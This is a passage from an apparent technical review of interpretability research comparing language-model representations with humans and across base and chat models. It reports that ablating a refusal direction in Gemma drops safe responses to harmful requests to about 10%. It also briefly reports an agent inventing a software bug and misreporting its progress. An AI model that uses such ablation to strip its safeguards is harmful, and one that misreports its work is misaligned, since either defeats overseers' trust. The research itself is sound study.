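The two distortions that Gröger and colleagues found are unlikely to explain this. In their simulations, RSA stayed near zero for unrelated activations of any width, and Xu and colleagues used the same layer position in every model instead of searching for the best match. However, they measured activations at the arrow, near the end of the network, where the model is about to produce the word. The activations may come to agree across prompts partly because that word is the same each time, and agreement did rise almost in step with accuracy. Comparing the arrangement with the model's own output vectors for those words would show how much this contributes. The prompts are also all lists of definitions, which are a much easier test of stability than the conversations in which Lampinen and colleagues saw answers change sides.

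To compare the activations with people, the team used several sets of human data. These are some of the results, alongside two older kinds of fixed word vectors. FastText learns only from text, while the sense vectors also use WordNet:

| Test | FastText | Sense vectors | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Match with people's odd-one-out choices | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
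| Objects placed in the right one of 23 categories | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

In the odd-one-out test, guessing would score 33%, and disagreement among people limits even a perfect model to about 68%. LLaMA3-70B scores a little over halfway between those two figures, and the sense vectors score nearly halfway. The large model's advantage is therefore modest on this test, but it is much larger on similarity ratings.

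The activations also predicted how people rate objects on particular properties, such as the speed of animals. For each property, the team subtracted the activation for one extreme from the activation for the other and compared each object's activation with the resulting direction. Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The model did worst on the age of clothing.

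The brain comparison used scans of three people looking at pictures of 720 objects. For each small region of the brain, the team fitted a linear formula that predicted its activity from the model's activations, then tested the formula on objects left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate than chance across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to particular categories. The method is essentially a linear probe with brain activity as the label. The result shows that the activations contain information related to brain activity, but the formula can give weight to whichever directions improve its predictions, so the model and the brain may still arrange the objects quite differently overall.

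Xu and colleagues point out that a model may not rely on these representations when it writes ordinary text. To test this, researchers would have to change how the representations are arranged inside the model and see whether its output changes.

### Agreement and its causes

The models consistently fall short of people on sensory information. LLaMA3-70B's odd-one-out choices were worst when people had relied on colour or texture, and its activations lacked much of the visual information in an embedding fitted to human choices. The comparison is a little unfair, because people saw photographs and the model read definitions. But *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by another team (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar gap between models and human ratings of about 4,400 words.

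One would expect this if the models had learned human concepts from human writing. People write a great deal about what objects are for and what kind of thing they are, and probably less about exactly how they look. Agreement with people is therefore good evidence that text contains much of human conceptual structure, but weak evidence that the model organised that structure itself.

Agreement among models has a similar limit as evidence. If models with different seeds and architectures arrange concepts alike, the arrangement does not depend on one training run or design. But developers train these models on heavily overlapping text, and co-occurrence alone can produce shared structure, as the circle of months shows. Models that learned the same circle from the same kind of text would therefore not be independent evidence for it, however many there were.

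The vision models provide a better test, although some, such as CLIP, learned from pictures with captions and so had access to language too. DINOv2 and MAE learned from pictures alone, and their agreement with language models on nearest neighbours was still higher for more capable language models, so shared text can't be the whole explanation. The models might agree because pictures and text reflect the same world, since dogs appear with leads in photographs as well as in sentences. The agreement could also come partly from people's choices about what to photograph, and from the test itself, in which the captions describe the same pictures that the vision models received.

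Shuffling doesn't separate these causes, because it destroys every connection between the items at once. A high calibrated score shows that two models share some structure, but that might be only the difference between animals and vehicles. Shuffling only within categories would test whether they share any finer structure. In the toy example, this means swapping dog with wolf or car with bus, but never dog with car.

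Researchers would have to vary the training text to find out whether it determines an arrangement. They could train several models with different seeds on ordinary text, and several more on a version that puts some words in new contexts, such as one that always describes January as midsummer. If January's position differed between the two groups but was consistent within each, the text would be responsible. The same design works for fine-tuning, where two models trained on the same dialogues may agree because of the dialogues or because they started with the same weights.

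## Changing a concept inside the model and watching the output

A probe can find information that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the representation of that information while the model is running, keep the input text the same, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They call this a causal intervention.

In an influential early example from 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet a probe could recover from its activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or none. The team then altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a disc flipped. The model then predicted mostly moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even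 for boards that no real game could reach, so the model can't simply have memorised games. In 2023, Nanda and others found that adding a single direction to the activations was enough to make such changes, provided that the probe distinguished "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white.

Later work raised doubts about how coherent a model's internal board is. In 2024, Vafa and others tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and different ones after lists that lead to different positions. A model trained on randomly generated games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, although its next moves were usually legal. A model trained on New York taxi routes nearly always suggested valid turns, but the street map implied by its routes contained streets that don't exist. So even if an intervention shows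 that a model uses a representation in the cases tested, the model's wider picture of the board or city may still be inconsistent.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Let *h* be an activation, *v* a direction of length one, and *h′* an activation from the same layer when the model processes another text. In the toy model, where youth lies along (1, 1, 0), the three kinds of intervention do this to dog, (3, 1, 4):

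| Intervention | New activation | What dog becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction | $h + \alpha v$ | (7, 5, 4), or puppy, when αv is (4, 4, 0) |
| Ablation removes the part of the activation along the direction | $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$ | (1, −1, 4) |
| Patching replaces that part with the matching part from another run | $h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$ | (7, 5, 4), or puppy, when the other run is on "kitten" |

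The patch copies only kitten's age, so the dog becomes a puppy, not a cat. Researchers can also patch several directions at once (a subspace) or the whole activation. Patching the whole activation would turn dog into kitten.

With steering, the researcher chooses the strength α, and a hard enough push in any direction will disrupt a model. The usual control is a random direction of equal length, but this is fairly weak because later layers hardly respond to many directions. A direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control. For example, pushing along the youth direction should turn dogs into puppies, while an equal push along the past tense direction should not.

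Ablation sets a score to zero, which may not be a neutral value. The four animals score between 4 and 12 for youth, so a score of 0 makes dog older than any of them. Setting the score to the average, 8, is a safer way to remove the age difference, and it turns both dog and puppy into (5, 3, 4). The control is to remove the same number of random directions, preferably ones that account for about as much of the variation in the activations.

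Patching uses values that occur in real text, but it can still combine values that never occur together. Besides a random subspace, a good control is a patch that should do nothing, such as copying the age of cat into dog. All three interventions also need a check for side effects. For example, an edit to a dog's age should not change the model's answer about the capital of France.

### A subspace for concepts in Llama-3.1 70B

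The reverse-dictionary experiments showed that a model's arrangement of objects stays much the same from one prompt to another, but they did not show that the model relies on this arrangement. The same team later tested this reliance in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), using the same task and THINGS objects. After 24 examples, Llama-3.1 70B named 88% of the objects correctly.

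To locate the relevant part of the activations, the team first found the principal components that explained 95% of the variance among objects at each layer. The components changed quickly from layer to layer until about layer 40, halfway through the network, and much less after that. The team then looked for one arrangement of the objects that all the middle and late layers share:

$$\min_{G,\,W_\ell}\ \sum_{\ell}\lVert G - X_\ell W_\ell\rVert_F^2$$

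Here $X_\ell$ holds the activations for all the objects at layer ℓ, *G* holds each object's position in the shared arrangement, and $W_\ell$ picks out the directions at layer ℓ that best reproduce that arrangement. Each layer can hold the arrangement in a different orientation. A shuffling test determined the number of dimensions. The method uses only activations, so it does not select directions for their effect on the output.

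For the causal test, Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt, which made the right word less likely. They then restored only the subspace, using activations from the uncorrupted prompt, and computed

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}}{\log p_{\text{clean}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the right word. If corruption lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.008 and the patch raises it to 0.5, recovery is 90%. The best results were 91% when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, 88% when their words were, and 98% when the new description was. All three peaks came around layers 40 to 42, and random subspaces with the same number of dimensions recovered far less.

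The subspace is nearly sufficient for the task. Keeping only the subspace at a layer left performance almost unchanged, except in the last few layers. But it isn't strictly necessary. Deleting it lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts the probability to about a third or less. Performance did not collapse, though, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer.

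Outperforming random subspaces is weaker evidence than it seems. The team chose the subspace because it holds most of the variation among objects, and a random one of equal size holds much less. Restoring most of what differs between two prompts should restore most of the answer. The subspace probably also contains much that the model doesn't need, since Bernas and colleagues preserved predictions while discarding most of the variation in activations.

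A further experiment gives better evidence that the model uses relations between concepts. The team took the step from one object's activation to another's, such as from sun to moon, under one set of examples. They then rotated it to fit the activations under a second set, using a rotation learned from other objects. Adding the rotated step to the second set's activation for the sun made the model favour "moon" almost as strongly as adding a step taken directly from that set. The effects were stronger in larger models. All the tasks were simple, such as naming objects, antonyms and capitals.

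### Directions for words a model could say

A subspace found from variation alone has no labels. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead computed one direction for each token in a model's vocabulary. The title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared hub that many brain processes can read. They looked for something that functions this way inside language models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

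The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts from small nudges. A nudge to an activation at layer ℓ changes the activations at the final layer, both at that position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the final activation responds to each number in the earlier one. The team averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

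Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's unembedding matrix, $W_U$, gives one vector per token. Moving an activation along that vector makes the model more likely to output the token, now or later. If a change to the activation makes "spider" more likely in one prompt and equally less likely in another, the two effects cancel when averaged across prompts, so the vector reflects a general tendency to output the word. To read an activation, researchers project it onto all the vectors and list the tokens with the highest scores.

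Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that fit the alternative in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

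Swaps of the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer ("eight"). This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the vector for "spider" has an effect beyond any trace of "eight" it contains.

A tougher control compares two parts of the same concept's representation. For each hidden intermediate concept, the team averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, without using the lens. They split the resulting direction into a part built from 25 lens vectors, which held only 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the concept's lens coordinates fixed, swapping the remainder redirected the answer on only 6%, so most of its effect had passed through the lens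 directions later in the model.

If the representation is a hub, a single swap should change the model's answers to many different questions. Swapping France for China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or in directions that don't match the words for them.

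### What survives without these directions

Some abilities don't depend on the lens directions, even when they require the same information as abilities that do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the activations at the accompanying question. The model answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

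The swap covered only the question, so the model could have identified the language from the untouched passage when it continued the text. Another experiment avoided this problem by making the change at every position. In text with a fixed line width, the team changed every representation of a number in the forties to one in the sixties. The model's answer for the length of a line changed from 46 to 65, but the model still broke lines in the same place.

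The team then removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Over the widest range, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a given passage. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies, open factual questions and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, as expected if the lens directions hold intermediate results.

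The paper describes the spared tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible, but acknowledges that it can't predict which group a new task will fall into. The division isn't simply between recall and reasoning, because the model can still recall a fact from a list of options but not unaided.

### The Assistant's perspective after post-training

The same paper compares a base model with the chat model made from it by post-training. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While the models are still processing the user's sentence, the top words in the lens are "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the post-trained model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" for the base model. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy also appeared earlier in the post-trained model than in the base model, although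 both models then wrote similar condolences.

Some differences concern the Assistant's behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 other characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high just before its reply, which never happened in the base model. In another test, the models had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, but the concept appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared on 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a trace of self-monitoring, but they had not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, caused these words to appear.

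These comparisons only read activations, so they show what differs after post-training but not whether the differences affect behaviour. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task, then tested it without interruptions. In cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, but the same ablation left the original model at 0.25. On a second benchmark, ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

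Fine-tuning therefore changed which concepts were active, and the model used them. But the original model already had vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honest", so the result is better evidence that training brought existing concepts into new situations than that it created new ones. The lens would also have difficulty finding a new concept, because it can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens in the vocabulary.

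### Replication on open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers have turned to open ones. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda finds the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. He expects the lens to be useful but limited in practice, mainly for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. Anthropic invited the review, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the work as an independent replication of some of the findings. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, provides ready-made lenses for 36 open models. Its developers warn that swaps easily push smaller models too far unless users edit fewer layers.

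The arrangement of the lens vectors also varies between models. In *J-space, open models*, Elie compared the arrangement of 4,096 common tokens using centred kernel alignment. Two separate calculations for the same model scored about 0.997, while different models at matching depths scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Elie also tested how long a nudge keeps affecting later tokens. In passages of 128 tokens, nudges to the middle layers seemed to keep their influence, as a working memory might. In passages of 4,096 tokens, that pattern disappeared, and nudges to the earliest layers lasted longest. Elie, who is not a specialist in the field, cautions that an AI agent designed and ran much of this work.

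### Which concept plays which part

The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active but not how they fit together. A plain sum of concepts has the same limitation: "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models combine each word with its role, such as subject or object. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates an activation as

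$$\hat{h} = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for a word, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. An algorithm fits these vectors, along with *W* and *b*, to the model's activations. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the team replaced all the activations of GPT-OSS-20b for the varying part of the input with the output of this formula. Accuracy dropped by at most 2.4 points. Giving every word the same role worked less well, so the roles matter. The team then subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject, and the model responded as if the sentence itself had changed. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected output 90% of the time on average. The formula also handled pairs of word and role left out of the fitting, though not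 convincingly in arithmetic. These are narrow tasks for which the researchers chose the possible roles themselves, and a good fit does not prove that the model uses exactly those roles.

### Waking a dormant pathway

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching a subspace can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Suppose that activations are (1, 0, 1) for dog and (−1, 0, −1) for cat, and that later layers compute twice the second number plus the third. The output is 1 for dog and −1 for cat. The first number differs between the animals but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it is always zero, so the model relies only on the third.

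Patching dog with cat's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) turns dog into (0, −1, 1). The output is then 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as for cat. The patch uses the species information in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is normally zero. Ablating this direction is also misleading, because it turns dog into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output to 0. Patching the first or second number alone reveals the problem, because neither patch changes the output. Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models, including GPT-2.

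In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others argued that this test also rejects sensible explanations, because a genuine representation can include components that have no effect on their own. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Whichever side is right, the danger is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output, which is not how the subspace in Llama-3.1 70B was found.

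Lens vectors are more exposed to this objection because they are constructed as directions to which the output is sensitive. In the example, a lens vector for "dog" would be (0, 2, 1), which lies mostly along the dormant number. The best reply is that swapping "spider" for "ant" produced the number of an ant's legs, and one swap of countries could change the capital, the language and the continent. A dormant pathway would have to contain all those facts, which is possible but much less likely than a pathway that merely favours one word.

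### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel raised a more general objection in 2025. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable through this map, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any non-linear function, researchers can match almost any algorithm to any network, under fairly mild assumptions. They demonstrated this with language models that had random weights, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models could not do this task, but the maps still passed every test.

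The objection resembles Pimentel's earlier argument about powerful probes, and the reply is similar. Researchers have to restrict the map before the test, so that a match is hard to find. The experiments on Llama-3.1 70B and Claude changed activations only along fixed directions or within linear subspaces. McCoy and colleagues restrict the map to a stricter form, which can fail to fit. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles, yet it fitted small networks worse than a scheme with 21 roles based on position. When the team built networks that did not combine words and roles systematically, DISCOVER also failed on combinations left out of the fitting.

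A test restricted to linear maps would miss a concept that a network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. In practice, researchers can fix the type of map in advance, leave some combinations of concepts out of the fit, and repeat the fit on a copy of the network with random weights.

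## What chat training adds to a base model

A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and others in 2024, learns its own dictionary from a base model and its chat model together. Unlike the Jacobian lens, it could therefore pick up a concept that only the chat model has and that has no one-word name. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the original crosscoder method greatly exaggerates what chat training adds. About two-thirds of the latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model were also present in the base model.

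### One list of scores, two dictionaries

The team ran the same text through both models and recorded each pair of activations at layer 13 of 26. The crosscoder's encoder turns each pair into a single list of scores, with one score $f_j$ for each latent *j*. Two decoders then use this list to rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

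Each latent therefore has one score but two vectors. A concept that matters equally in both models needs two vectors of similar length. If the concept appears only in the chat model, the base vector has nothing to rebuild and can shrink to zero. The relative norm difference expresses this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

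If a latent's chat vector has length 2, a base vector of length 1.8 gives a difference of 0.55, and one of length 0.1 gives 0.975. Minder and colleagues call latents above 0.9 chat-only, latents below 0.1 base-only, and latents between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

### How the penalty creates false differences

The original crosscoder keeps its scores sparse with an L1 penalty, like the one some sparse autoencoders use. The penalty for each latent is its score times the sum of its two vectors' lengths, $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

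Minder and colleagues call the first one *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes 2 to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation, and the loss is the squared error plus the size *x* of the reconstructed contribution. The chat model's loss, (2 − *x*)² + *x*, is smallest at *x* = 1.5, and the base model's loss, (0.5 − *x*)² + *x*, is smallest at *x* = 0. The base vector therefore shrinks to zero, and the latent counts as chat-only even though the concept is present in the base model at a quarter of the strength. Without the penalty, the relative norm difference would have been 0.875, below the cut-off.

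The second is *latent decoupling*. Suppose that a concept has a score of 3 and a vector of length 1 in each model. One shared latent incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same score incur a combined penalty of 3 + 3 = 6 and rebuild both activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder may split one concept into two latents that each seem specific to one model.

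A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, avoids both problems in principle. It keeps only the highest scores across a whole batch of text, an average of 100 per token in this study. It doesn't penalise vector length, so a short base vector can remain if it improves the reconstruction. It also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because the split uses two of the limited number of scores where a shared latent would use one.

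### Checking for a latent in the base model

To find out how often these errors occur, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat vector and finds the multiplier β that makes it fit the base model's activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the test score is the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

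Suppose a latent is active on ten tokens, with a score of 1 each time, and its chat vector has length 1. The chat activations all measure 4 along this vector, so the best multiplier is 4. The base activations measure 4 on seven of the tokens and 0 on the other three, so the best multiplier is their average, 2.8, and the ratio is 0.7. The latent is mostly shared, even if its base vector in the crosscoder has length zero.

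Running the test separately on the parts of the base activation that the crosscoder did and did not reconstruct shows which error occurred. With complete shrinkage, the concept is in the unreconstructed part, while with latent decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other latents have supplied it.

These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, using crosscoders with 73,728 latents:

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
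|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

BatchTopK also does better when the comparison uses the same number of latents from each crosscoder. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in each, 979 from BatchTopK had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 from L1. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, where 50% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6, compared with 13% for BatchTopK.

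But 134 isn't a count of the concepts that chat training added, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. For example, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. Kissane and others had trained an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the same layer of the same two models, without Gemma's chat format, and found 265 chat-only latents.

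### Personal questions, refusals and the price of gold

Many of the 134 latents are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, feelings and preferences. Its activation reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another responds when the model lacks the information it needs. Its activation is 52 when the user asks for the current price of gold and 0 when asked what determines that price. Other latents respond to false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary, and the length of answer the user wants.

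Several latents concern refusal, with different latents for different reasons to refuse. One is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another is active on the remark but not the request. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each of these while it processed a question about making cheese. The first led the model to say that it could not provide instructions, citing safety, and the second led it to warn about stereotypes. In both cases, the model then went on to discuss cheese.

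The paired questions share most of their words, so these latents probably detect more than single words. However, the team wrote only a few test questions for each latent, and wrote them after forming a guess about it. The examples are therefore better evidence of what the latents respond to than of how reliably they respond.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A chat model can use these positions to gather information about a request before it starts to answer. Some of the difference may arise simply because the base model's training probably did little to teach it what the markers mean.

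### From base activations to chat predictions

To test whether the latents affect the output, the team took the base model's activation, added the chat vectors for a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by its score, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unaltered chat model, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The baseline was the base model's activation with nothing added.

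Using all the latents replaced the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction and kept only the part of the base model's activity that its reconstruction didn't explain. This cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so they capture similar information about chat behaviour, although they divide it up differently.

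The team next took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and split them in half. Over the nine early tokens, the more chat-specific half cut the divergence by 50% and the other half cut it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norm difference did no better than the other, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling corrected this.

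The 50% result is good evidence that the BatchTopK ranking tracks something the chat model uses. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison matched the two halves for how much they changed the activations, because model-specific latents tend to be active more often.

The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full responses, replacing only the part of the activation that it couldn't reconstruct cut the divergence slightly more than replacing the part it could. The latents work best at the start of a reply, where the two models differ most. Simply using the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else did at least as well as the chat-specific half of the latents.

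### New concepts or old ones in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old concept that is now active in new places. Latent scaling doesn't solve this. In the toy calculation, β depends only on the ten tokens where the latent is active. The ratio could still be 0 even if the base model represents the same concept on thousands of other tokens, perhaps when characters in a novel discuss their fears.

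In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs the two latents were active together, as latent decoupling would predict, but in 60% they were active mostly in different contexts. For that 60%, the two models seem to represent the concepts similarly but use them in different contexts.

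In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had such a close match among the shared or base-only latents. This counts against the simplest kind of reuse, in which the chat model activates a single old direction in new contexts. A chat-only latent could still be a combination of several old directions.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts become active and how strongly, instead of creating new ones. They trained SAEs on the activations of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied the same SAEs, without further training, to the chat models. The share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5% with the move from web text to chat text, and by another 2–3% with the move from the base model to the chat model. The increase was much smaller for Qwen2.5, which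 Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

The team tested whether the base SAEs worked only because the two models' activations are nearly the same. They selected tokens on which the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9, roughly 13–17% of tokens, and compared the sets of active latents. The number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, they would share between 18 and 67 of them. The SAEs' reconstructions were also closer to the chat activations than the base activations were.

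Galichin and colleagues used refusal as the test case. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction. They then tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-model latents that harmful requests activated most in the chat model. The best combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. But removing this combination from the chat model's activations prevented refusals about as effectively as removing the original. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Adding the combination made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

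When the team instead chose the 64 latents by their activity in the base model, the combination was much less effective. Removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it almost never caused a refusal. Only five latents were on both lists. These results show that chat training changed which latents respond to harmful requests. But the team took the base activations at a line break and the chat activations at the end of the chat template, so some of the difference may come from the format.

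### What a frozen dictionary can show

Good reconstruction can't rule out a new concept in the chat model, because the SAE in this experiment can only represent the chat model's activations using the base model's latents. In the earlier toy dictionary, the activation (4, 3) equalled 5 × husky, but a dictionary without a husky item could rebuild it just as well from 4 × snow and 3 × dog. If a model learned about huskies during fine-tuning, that dictionary would still reconstruct the new activation, and the change would look like a new mixture of snow and dog.

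A crosscoder has the opposite bias, because it can assign a chat-only latent to an old concept that now appears in new contexts. The feature drift results and the 134 chat-only latents are therefore compatible. They could even reflect the same change, in which chat training taught the model to activate a group of old directions together. This would count as new organisation if the model used the combination as a unit, but neither study tests whether it does.

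Steering the base model would help to distinguish the two accounts. If adding a chat-only latent's vector to the base model's activations produces the matching behaviour, and adding an unrelated vector does not, then the base model's later layers already respond to the latent's direction. In that case, fine-tuning probably only changed when that direction becomes active. If the latent's vector has no effect, the result is less clear, because the base model might represent the same concept in a different direction.

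*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in its method for studying models fine-tuned on narrow data. The method uses a new crosscoder because the standard one tends to miss small, rare changes. Kassem and colleagues explain that rare changes contribute little to the total error, so frequent shared latents take up the limited places. Minder and colleagues found no chat-only equivalents when they used BatchTopK to compare Gemma's chat model with a version fine-tuned on medical text.

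Their solution is to reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared and to add another term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is an activation, "ft" marks the fine-tuned model, each *W* holds one decoder's vectors, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the scores of the reserved latents, which have to predict the difference between the two activations. The team also trained the crosscoder on replies written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning are easier to find. Across ten fine-tuned models, they report latents that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour. If a standard crosscoder finds no differences, that is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left a model's concepts unchanged.

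### Similar activations, different latents

A simple comparison of activations can also miss changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. After training on 2,000 logical inference problems, the activations at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, but the scores from an SAE trained on the original model had a similarity of only 0.557. After training on harmful requests, the two similarities were 0.980 and 0.707. The starting model was already a chat model, so these figures show the effect of further fine-tuning, not of the step from base to chat.

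Chopra concludes that concepts change greatly even though activations appear stable. A similarity of 0.96 is compatible with such a change, because two activations of equal length can still differ by 28% of that length. The large part that activations share also keeps the score high, as it did for dog and cat.

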